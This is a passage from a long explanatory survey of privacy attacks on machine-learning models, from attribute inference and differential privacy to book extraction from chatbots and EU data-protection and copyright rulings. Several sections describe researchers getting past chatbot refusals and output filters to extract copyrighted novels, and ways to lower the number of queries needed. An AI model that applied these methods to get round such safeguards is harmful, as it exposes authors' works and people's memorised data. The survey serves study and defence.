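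On this view, Fredrikson and colleagues chose the wrong baseline. In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, Francis and Wagner (2024) propose comparing an attack's success on people in the training data with its success on people outside it. By that measure, the warfarin attack's gain shrinks from 22 points to 3, which they call negligible. They apply similar reasoning to the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 statistics, which helped persuade the Bureau to adopt differential privacy. With the best available data on names and addresses, the attack was right about race and ethnicity 75% of the time. Guessing the majority group of each person's census block was equally accurate and covered more people. A later attack found a leak that this baseline can't explain, with 95% precision for about 900,000 people.

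Suppose the invented patient was one of the 2,644 training patients, along with 898 others who had genotype A/A and an average dose of 23 mg. If the model's prediction for A/A were simply the group's average, including her 21 mg would lower it by about 0.002 mg. That would change the attacker's 50% estimate for her true genotype by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The population pattern, combined with her dose, raised that estimate from 34% to 50%, and would have done so even if she had never joined the study.

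Suppose the model has memorised its training records, so that it returns a patient's exact dose when queried with that patient's record and the group average otherwise. The attacker tries all three genotypes and gets 42, 32 and 21.0 mg. The last is exactly her dose, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the attacker is now almost certain that she is A/A. If she had stayed out of the data, the answers would have been 42, 32 and 23 mg and the attacker would still be only 50% sure. Her record therefore accounts for the rise from 50% to near certainty, while the earlier rise from 34% to 50% comes from the population.

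Differential privacy limits only how much her record can raise an attacker's confidence about her genotype. If changing the genotype in one record counts as a one-record difference, and δ is 0, an attacker who already gives A/A a 50% probability can raise it to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, whatever the model returns. The guarantee requires noise even for the average, which looks harmless, because someone who knew every other patient's dose and the exact average could calculate her dose.

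The rise from 34% to 50% can persist at any value of ε, and it will persist whenever the model still predicts doses well. Limiting queries doesn't help, because the attack needs only a handful. Adding noise to the answers helps only if it hides the relation between genes and dose, which is what doctors want from the model. In the simulated trial, the noise required for ε ≤ 1 with 2,644 patients probably hid this relation, which protected the patients' genes but also made the doses dangerous.

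Membership can also reveal an attribute directly. For example, learning that someone's record was used to train the hospital model reveals that they have the disease. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) gives two conditions that must hold for an attacker to be certain of an unknown attribute. The training data must cover the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to someone else with the same known attributes. All the matching records must also have the same value for the unknown attribute.

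### Guessing without the model

Imputation is an old statistical technique for filling in missing values from known patterns. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) asked how much a model helps an attacker who could already do this. They trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the total, from 10,000 training records with the ethnicity removed. The researchers measured the share of correct guesses among the 100 patients the attacker was most confident about.

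| Complete records the attacker holds | Imputation, no model | Imputation plus queries | Imputation plus the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Queries without imputation scored 28%, the same as random guessing. An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained nothing from the model. An attacker with 50 records gained a little from queries and a lot from the parameters, because the model had learned a pattern that 50 records were too few to show. Most of the gains from queries in these experiments were within the margin of error, so keeping the parameters secret gave some protection.

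Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 didn't stop the attack that used the parameters. Without imputation, the attack was right 49% of the time about training patients and 48% of the time about patients outside the training data. The model's accuracy at its intended task fell from 46% to 30%. Jayaraman and Evans also removed the most exposed patients, about 39 per run, and retrained the model without them, but about 23 of them were still exposed.

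### The harm to the person

That experiment also supports the opposing view, because withholding their data would not have protected those 23 patients. Jayaraman and Evans point out that someone harmed by a correct guess about a sensitive fact doesn't care which kind of inference produced it. They accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the pattern it learned is already public. But often the pattern isn't public, and the model lets outsiders make inferences they couldn't make before. An insurer could use a hospital group's unpublished model to estimate the health of people who had never visited its hospitals.

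Acs and colleagues consider inferences about large groups acceptable but concede that some can still do harm, and they want an ethics committee to review each release. They leave open whether inferences about the inhabitants of a single building are acceptable, since that may depend on the building's size. The two sides largely agree about what differential privacy does but disagree about whether to call the inferences it still allows a privacy problem. Either way, preventing those inferences means restricting who may use a model and for what. Fredrikson and colleagues suggested strict access control for cases where privacy and usefulness conflict.

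*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) looked at groups of people instead of averages. It compared imputation with two attacks that use a model, in five occupation groups where the missing attribute was unusually predictable. In the three most vulnerable groups, the attacks beat an imputer working from imperfect outside data. An idealised imputer did about as well as the attacks in two of those three, so there the model seems to have revealed mainly a general pattern. An attacker with poor outside data would still have gained from learning that pattern.

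### Inferring traits from what people write

Anyone who can write a prompt can use a language model to make general inferences. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research concentrates too much on memorisation, cites a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues in which models worked out location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation with no direct identifiers. For instance, a complaint about scraping ice off the car before a night shift on the ward suggests a hospital worker in a cold climate. *Position* found that only 5.8% of published work on privacy in language models deals with this kind of indirect inference, and that much of that work concerns older techniques.

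*Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) formally defines the attack. The attacker puts a person's text into a prompt template that asks for attributes such as age, location and gender, and the score is the number of correct answers across all attributes and people. The person need not appear in the training data. As in the warfarin example, the model supplies the population pattern, and the text takes the place of the known dose. Private training therefore doesn't prevent the attack at any ε that leaves the model able to understand the text.

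Other tests from 2026 vary how much the attacker sees. *InferPriv* (2026) evaluates leakage through AI assistants by giving the guessing model one outgoing message and allowing three ranked guesses about the writer. A request for transport or a special meal doesn't count as a private attribute, though the medical condition behind it might. One message is limited evidence, but *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that leakage can accumulate over repeated conversations.

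Accuracy needs a baseline here too. Francis and Wagner describe an attack that correctly infers the sex of 80% of computer scientists by always guessing "male". A language model could score well on a programming forum in the same way, and a count of correct answers would not reveal that strategy. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) makes a more informative comparison by running the same inference on a person's comments before and after anonymisation. The drop in correct guesses measures how much the removed clues revealed. Rewriting the text also works where private training cannot, because the evidence about the writer is in the text.

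## Extracting whole books from commercial chatbots

A language model that prints ten pages of a novel word for word must have stored those pages in its parameters, which researchers call memorisation. By contrast, a model that helps someone guess a stranger's genes or job may have learned only a general pattern. Memorised text can't always be extracted, because doing so may take an impractical number of prompts.

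Books suit this research well because anyone can check a chatbot's output against a published novel, whereas only the owner of a private email archive could check for leaked emails. Books are also the subject of dozens of lawsuits, in which judges have to decide, among other things, whether a model that has memorised a text counts as a copy of it.

### Models that anyone can download

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public parameters on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. As in Hayes and colleagues' extraction test, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which yielded about 27,000 overlapping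 stretches for *The Great Gatsby*.

The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. If a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting 50 in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and an attacker would need about 190 attempts on average. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which means an average of a thousand attempts or fewer.

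By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*, which an average over all 200 books would not have shown. Given the first few words of the opening chapter, the model reproduced the whole Harry Potter novel nearly word for word every time. The researchers used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely.

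### The test on four commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a chatbot usually train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter its output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether long passages could still be extracted. In August and September 2025 they tried thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In the main tests they supplied only a short snippet from the start of each book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied after the researchers circumvented their safeguards.

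To score the output, the researchers found runs of words that matched the book exactly and in the same order. They joined neighbouring runs if no more than two words separated them, and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. They then joined the remaining passages if no more than ten words separated them, and discarded any result shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of matched words left, as a share of the words in the book. A close paraphrase or an isolated exact quotation of 90 words therefore scores zero. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote scenes with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones* and scored 0% for that book.

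These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the novel reproduced | Longest run (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most of the other tests extracted 10% or less of the book. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could continue it.

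The table is not a ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one and mostly reported the best run. For Gemini, they chose the settings that recovered the most text from this same novel. They extracted more text from GPT-4.1 when they gave it more of each book's own text, so its low score partly reflects refusals. They explicitly decline to conclude that Claude memorises more than the others or that GPT-4.1 is safer.

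The scores are also weak evidence of how much of an ordinary book could be extracted, since the researchers mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. They are even weaker evidence for private documents. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites earlier work in which memorisation rose with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text appeared in the training data. A patient's letter will usually appear there at most once, whereas a famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web.

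Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer commercial models since, so it is unclear how much of the problem their makers have fixed.

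### How long a match has to be

A model can easily match nine words of a text by coincidence, but not 9,070. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call a match extraction. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested shorter matches by having OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, complete passages from Wikipedia. It correctly produced 7.54% of the ten-token endings it had trained on. It also produced about 1.84% of the endings of comparable passages outside its training data, which it could not have memorised, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks were just predictable text.

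They turn this comparison into a test with a known error rate. Suppose a researcher has 999 passages that a model never trained on, and calculates how likely the model is to reproduce each one. If a suspect passage scores strictly higher than all 999, the researcher can claim that the model memorised it. The chance of making that claim about a comparable passage from outside the training data is at most 0.1%.

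The test depends on finding comparable passages. One suggestion is to use Wikipedia entries written after the model's training, but these have the same date problem that spoiled the membership tests on WikiMIA. Here, that problem could make the threshold too low and lead to false claims of memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues accept that matching can only be a best effort.

A prompt can also make a model produce text it has not memorized. The simplest way is to tell a chatbot to repeat a sentence. A subtler method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. This worked on Llama 2 13B for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take, but it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

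*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), who is also an author of the other book studies described here, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure is invalid. The measure counts any match of five consecutive words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Each prompt also contained a detailed summary of the passage, often with phrases from it, so a capable model could produce many five-word matches by expanding the summary.

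Two of the study's results support the objection. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on made-up stories instead of real novels, the measure still gave 19.4% for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, although they described the experiment as showing almost no extraction. In 24 of the 243 tests, the measure put the memorised share of a book at between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched the corresponding passage for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts the longest runs, of up to about 460 words, as genuine, and agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text that a chatbot would normally withhold. The share of each book that the models had memorised is unknown, because the researchers didn't run the same test on books published after the models' training.

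### Counting the queries an attacker needs

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Liu and colleagues call an interface (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected run of l tokens. As with the length of a cryptographic key, each extra unit of b doubles the attacker's work.

Estimating b takes a single pass of the protected text through the model and no attacks. At each position, the researchers note where the true next token ranks among the model's predictions. Many interfaces let a user restrict the choice to the k likeliest tokens, and also set the temperature, which controls how evenly the chances are spread among them. If the true token ranks r-th, the attacker's best option is to allow exactly r tokens and make them almost equally likely, which gives the true token a chance of 1/r. A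 smaller k excludes it, and a larger k adds competitors. (The formal proof has the temperature going to zero, which would leave only the top token with any chance. It should be going up, as the main text has it.)

For a run of l tokens with ranks r₁ to r_l, the highest possible probability is therefore

p = 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l,

and b is −log₂ p for the most exposed run in the protected text.

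If every true token in a run of 50 ranks first, p is 1 and b is 0, so one query is enough. If ten of them rank second and the rest first, p is 1/2¹⁰ and b is 10, so the attacker needs 1,024 queries on average. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,024 queries and reaches 99% after about 4,700. With twenty tokens ranked second, the average rises to about a million queries.

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because one leak can do irreversible harm. It assumes that the attacker adjusts the sampling settings for each token according to its rank, which requires already knowing the text. Ordinary sampling could take many more attempts. For example, if the model gave each of the forty first-ranked tokens a probability of 0.99 and each of the ten second-ranked tokens 0.3, getting the exact run would take about 250,000 attempts rather than 1,024.

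Extracting any one of several protected passages is easier than extracting a particular one. If each of 1,000 passages takes at least a million queries to extract, extracting any one of them might take only about a thousand. In general, protecting M passages lowers b by at most log₂ M.

Famous novels take relatively few queries to extract. Grok 3 produced 70% of the Harry Potter novel in 52 requests to continue, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77% in 171. A query limit would have to be very strict to prevent this. It helps much more with text that takes a million attempts to extract, as long as the attacker can't spread the queries over many accounts.

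### Why membership inference is a poor guide to extraction

A membership attack depends on how much a record changed the model, whereas extraction depends only on how likely the model is to produce the text, whatever the reason.

An attacker may be able to extract a text without being able to tell whether a particular document was in the training data, or the reverse. Suppose a line of poetry appears on thousands of web pages, and the model completes it nine times out of ten whether or not one more page containing it is added to the training data. Anyone can extract the line, but a membership attack on that page would do no better than guessing. Conversely, suppose training on a private letter raises the probability of a 50-token stretch of it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹². An attacker who could see the probabilities and compare them with those of other models would easily notice this hundred-million-fold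 increase, but extracting the stretch would still take about a trillion attempts.

Real models have memorised text that would take too many queries to extract in practice, as the 230,000 attempts needed for Hayes and colleagues' easiest record suggest. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with similar books outside it. Depending on the book, a 50-token passage's probability was too high to be explained by ordinary predictability once it passed a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore be good evidence of memorisation, but at a thousand queries a second the passage would take about 30,000 years to appear. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling a text extractable only if the model has demonstrably memorised it and would almost certainly output it within a realistic number of queries.

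Liu and colleagues tested the relation between membership attacks and extraction on GPT-2 models fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The easiest passages to extract were either repetitive, such as form emails and standard notices, or unusually distinctive. Membership attacks that used the model's raw loss picked out many of the same passages, because the raw loss measures how likely the model is to produce a text. Stronger membership attacks correct for how predictable a text is, for example by comparing the loss with a reference model's. These agreed with the extraction results much less, because the corrected score measures how much training changed the text's likelihood.

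An extraction attack can also use membership scores to choose among candidate outputs. Al Sahili and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model. They prompted it with 50 tokens from its training data, generated 20 possible continuations and used each of about a dozen scores to pick the continuation most likely to be the original. Choosing the continuation the model rated most probable was right for up to 50.7% of the prompts. A few membership scores did slightly better, most did about as well, and two did consistently worse. The prompts came from a benchmark designed for extraction research, so the 50.7% is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on ordinary training text.

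Differential privacy has the same limitation. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the reconstruction bound from the first section limits a secret with a prior probability of one in a million to appearing with probability of about 7 in a million, but a passage with a prior of 0.5 can appear with probability up to 0.88. If ten records contain the secret, ε for the ten together is 20, and the secret's limit rises to 99.8%.

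Liu and colleagues also present a formal proof that low distinguishability, meaning that an attacker can hardly tell whether a record was used, does not ensure low extraction. They compare the upper limits on the two risks at ε = 2. The attacker's advantage in distinguishing is at most 0.76, as noted earlier, while the limit on extraction depends on the passage's prior. When the prior is above about 0.30, the extraction limit is higher than the distinguishing limit, and they conclude that protection against distinguishing does not carry over to extraction.

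The argument doesn't establish this, because it only compares upper limits on what an attacker can achieve. It may be that no attacker comes near either limit, and the proof gives no example of a model that is private and also leaks text. The two limits are also on different scales, since only the distinguishing advantage has the prior subtracted. For the passage with a prior of 0.5, subtracting the prior from the other limit in the same way gives (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76, and the difference disappears. The proof also contains a numerical slip. It limits the condition to ε below 1.94 when the prior is less than a third, but with a prior of 0.33 the condition holds up to an ε of about 4.2.

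The line of poetry proves that the conclusion is still correct. If training ignored the extra page, ε for that page would be 0, which is perfect privacy, but the model would still complete the line nine times out of ten.

### What the interface can prevent

Refusals make a model less likely to output memorised text but don't remove that text from the model. In the book tests, they stopped GPT-4.1 after one chapter in the main run but didn't stop Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 from continuing the Harry Potter novel. Because refusing is learned behaviour, a company can test how often it fails but can't use it to guarantee that extraction would take some minimum number of queries. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a service that lets customers fine-tune its models is more exposed.

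An output filter works outside the model, checking each answer for overlap with protected text and interrupting it if it finds any. Gemini's interface cut off some early runs with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the final run still recovered three quarters of the novel. A filter that looks for exact copies can miss a copy with small changes. Such changes also split up matching passages, so Ahmed and colleagues had to join the pieces to measure extraction.

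Filters are more practical for novels than for personal data. A company can check answers against a list of published books, but to filter private records it has to keep a copy of them alongside the chatbot, where attackers could steal it. If the filter checks against the training data, a blocked answer also reveals that the text was in that data, so the filter prevents extraction but makes membership inference easier.

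Beam search recovered a whole novel from Llama 3.1 70B in a single deterministic run, but users can't run it when the model's probabilities are hidden. The commercial interfaces in the book tests didn't offer beam search. A passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing under ordinary sampling would take a thousand attempts on average, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note that someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can often get a near-exact copy in one attempt.

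Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the probabilities an interface returns and report a large effect, but their estimate of the queries needed to extract a passage probably exaggerates it. The estimate uses 1/r only for tokens whose probabilities the interface shows, and the ordinary sampling probability for the rest. If an interface shows no probabilities, a passage in which every true token ranks first with a probability of 0.9 gets an estimate of about 190 queries. But a user who can set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its top token, gets the passage on the first try. When Liu and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's interface, it hid probabilities and let users adjust such settings.

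Fixing the settings closes that gap, but OpenAI's GPT-5 was the only one of the five surveyed interfaces that did this. In the example with ten second-ranked tokens, an attacker would need about 250,000 queries under a fixed ordinary setting, compared with 1,024 in the worst case. Fixing the settings makes little difference for text that the model has memorised thoroughly. If every token has a probability of 0.999, ordinary sampling produces a run of 50 tokens 95% of the time.

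Changes to training can remove some of the memorised text. Liu and colleagues estimated the share of book passages that an attacker could expect to extract from versions of Llama 3.1 8B within 2³² queries, about 4.3 billion. The share was 20% for the original model and 0.4% for a version that had been through instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) and then further training to discourage word-for-word reproduction. Limiting the visible probabilities as well lowered the estimate to 0.03%, but that last reduction is reliable only if users can't change the settings.

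Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy also made extraction rarer. Lowering ε further made only a modest difference, especially for ten-token sequences, which are often predictable anyway. The experiment added noise only while fine-tuning a small model, whereas the later VaultGemma used differential privacy for its whole training run.

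## When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. If a trained model holds no such information, the GDPR doesn't cover storing, copying or running it. Whether the GDPR covers a model therefore depends partly on whether training data can leak out of it.

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common positions, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not, and that regulators must decide case by case.

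Whether a model is anonymous matters most when a company trained it unlawfully, for example on personal data it had no right to collect. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the breach should not affect its later use. If the model still holds personal data, the breach may make later use unlawful too, and another company should check how the developer trained the model before deploying it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a law firm's comparison of the competing views, warns that this check would take considerable effort. The GDPR covers personal data that users type into their prompts even if the model is anonymous.

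### The test

European regulators treat a model as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. That depends on the time and money an attempt would take, the available technology, any other information the person making the attempt has, the training data and who has access to the model.

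The test is strict. It applies to every person, so a model with a good average score still fails if an attack exposes the data of a few people. Keeping the parameters secret isn't enough, because the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure. Personal data still counts if the model has encoded it as numbers or gets it wrong. Some models fail by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

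The EDPB sets no number for "insignificant", such as a success rate, a count of queries or a value of ε. It took the word from the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in the 2016 Breyer case that the risk is insignificant if identifying the person is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. That test helps a regulator judge a single attempt to identify one person, but not whether an attack that finds 0.3% of members is acceptable.

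The test also lacks a baseline for what an attacker could infer about people outside the training set. It covers any personal data about people in the training set, and the EDPB lists attribute inference among the attacks to test for. On a literal reading, the warfarin attack on a training patient could count against the dosing model, even though the attack worked almost as well on patients outside the data.

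### The evidence regulators can ask for

The company has to show that its model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm this from the company's documents, it can conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB suggests looking at:

- how the company chose its data sources, and whether it filtered out personal data or replaced names with codes
- how it trained the model, including any steps against overfitting and any use of differential privacy
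- what it did to make the model's answers less likely to reveal training data
- the results of attacks on the model, including membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction and attempts to make it repeat training text, with details of who ran them, when and how
- risk assessments, code reviews, advice from the company's data protection officer, and the ratio of training data to parameters

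None of these tests is conclusive, and the EDPB notes that passing one is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. A company that ran only a simple loss attack, rather than a stronger one such as LiRA, could report a reassuring result for a model that leaks training data.

The ratio of data to parameters is also a weak indicator on its own, because extra passes over the same data make a model leak more without changing the ratio.

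### A hospital classifier and a public chatbot

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 5,000 patients who all have the same infectious disease, so learning that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Staff see only the label the classifier returns, which is correct for about 95% of the training patients and 85% of other patients. A nurse who thinks there is a 1% chance that her neighbour was in the data enters the neighbour's details and gets a label she knows is correct. This raises her estimate to only 1.1%. Repeating the query returns the same label. Slightly altered queries could reveal more, but the hospital can log and limit them, and staff are bound by confidentiality. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one, so the hospital has a good case for treating the model as anonymous as far as queries are concerned.

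A thief who copied the model's parameters could run a much stronger attack, and training reference models for such a small classifier would take little compute. Membership would be especially easy to detect if the hospital had trained the classifier with many passes over so few records. The hospital's case therefore depends on how much the classifier memorised and how well the hospital protects the file.

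Private training would also limit the risk from theft. If the guarantee covers all of a patient's data, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a thief who starts with a 1% suspicion that the patient's data was used in training could raise it to at most 2.7%. At ε = 4 the limit would be 36%. A regulator would probably reject a rise to 36% if the guarantee were the only evidence of anonymity, but nobody has decided whether 2.7% is insignificant.

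An unknown number of people can query a public chatbot using unknown methods, and its training text contains names. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, gives the example of asking ChatGPT who heads the Swiss data protection authority. If the chatbot answers correctly from its parameters, and not from a web search, then one ordinary question has produced personal data about someone in the training data, and the likelihood of that is hard to call insignificant. Because the test applies to every person, the model fails even if users can obtain personal data about only one well-known official.

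The missing number would matter for a chatbot whose developer had tried to remove all names and other identifying details from the training text. Suppose one letter slipped through and was as hard to extract as the easiest record in Hayes and colleagues' test. Extracting it would take about 230,000 attempts, which would cost about $230 at a tenth of a cent each. A determined stalker would pay that, but would also need to know how the letter began. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the model is anonymous.

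### The Hamburg view

Five months before the opinion, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg reached the opposite conclusion in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The authority argued that language models don't store personal data, even if a chatbot built on one can output it, because a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024).

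On this view, storing a language model is not processing personal data, but people keep their rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, they can ask the provider or operator for information, correction or deletion. A company could presumably comply by filtering the answers, without changing the model.

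The argument is plausible for most training text, which has only a slight effect on the parameters, but it is much weaker for memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced a whole novel from its opening words, and if a model did the same with a letter that named its author, the link to that person would be as direct as in a database. The Hamburg view also seems to imply that a developer who published such a model's parameters would disclose no personal data, although anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter.

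VISCHER takes a position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so the same model may contain personal data in one application but not in another, depending on whether users are likely to enter that prompt. The EDPB's view has prevailed among regulators so far, including in Germany, where the *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) by the BfDI, the federal data protection commissioner, starts from the premise that models may contain personal data.

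### What has changed since the opinion

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had passed comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. After the ruling, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no means reasonably likely to identify the people concerned.

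In July 2026, the EDPB adopted the same approach in draft guidelines on anonymisation, and it took comments until 30 October. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final version is meant to replace the 2014 guidance that Opinion 28/2024 tells regulators to use.

For models, this approach probably helps the hospital more than the chatbot company. If the hospital's training records contained no names, another clinic that received the classifier might have no realistic way to link anything in it to a patient, so the model could be anonymous for the clinic but not for the hospital. If the chatbot has memorised a letter that includes its author's name, anyone who extracts the letter can identify the author.

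EU governments also want to amend the GDPR itself, and agreed their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when coded data counts as personal. The privacy group noyb warns that user IDs, IP addresses and similar identifiers would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Both accounts could be right, since a new article can change how regulators apply a definition without changing its wording.

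Another proposed article could give companies less reason to argue that their models are anonymous. According to noyb, companies that develop or use AI would be presumed to have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs people's objections to the use of their data, so they would not need consent. They could then usually hold the data lawfully even if the model was not anonymous. People would keep a right to object in specific cases. None of this is law yet. When The Paypers reported on it in late October, the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

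### The same question in copyright

If a model contains a copy of a book or song, each duplicate of the model may infringe copyright even if nobody ever extracts the text, and a court could order the model destroyed. No US court has yet ruled on whether models contain such copies. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

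At one extreme, a short prompt reliably extracts the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, and Lemley and Cooper expect a court to treat that as a copy. At the other, many books don't come out after thousands of attempts, and they say those books are not in the model in any meaningful legal sense.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a prompt produces a passage from a book once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 outputs can't all have been stored in advance, because a model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper argue that the matching output probably wasn't stored either, and that the model holds only the ingredients for it. They are less sure when that output is much more likely than any other single continuation, because beam search would then extract it every time. They call their conclusion tentative and unsatisfying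 as policy.

Data protection law sets a lower threshold. If a model output a private person's home address once in 1,000 attempts, Lemley and Cooper's argument suggests that it holds no copy of the text containing the address. A regulator could still hardly call the risk insignificant, since a simple script can send 1,000 requests.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, in its lawsuit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* describes the reasoning. Simple questions such as "What is the chorus of the song [title]?" made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost exactly, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. The court held that storing the lyrics as probabilities counts as copying, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in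 the model the lyrics were.

These lyrics were so easy to extract that Lemley and Cooper's approach would probably give the same result. The court's reasoning may cover more cases than theirs, since it did not require the model to produce the text every time. In July 2026 the same chamber ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. According to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), it held that a model contains a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the whole work. But GEMA had obtained the disputed songs by entering their original lyrics, titles and musical styles, as DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports. Suno has said it will appeal.

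England's High Court decided in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the Getty Images photographs it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper point out that this case involved a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two courts may disagree less than their rulings suggest.

OpenAI appealed the lyrics ruling to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thinks the case might go on to the EU Court of Justice. OpenAI argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply call up, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. The appeal appears to be still pending, as there was no final decision by 31 July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma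 Suno*.

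## A language model trained with differential privacy: VaultGemma

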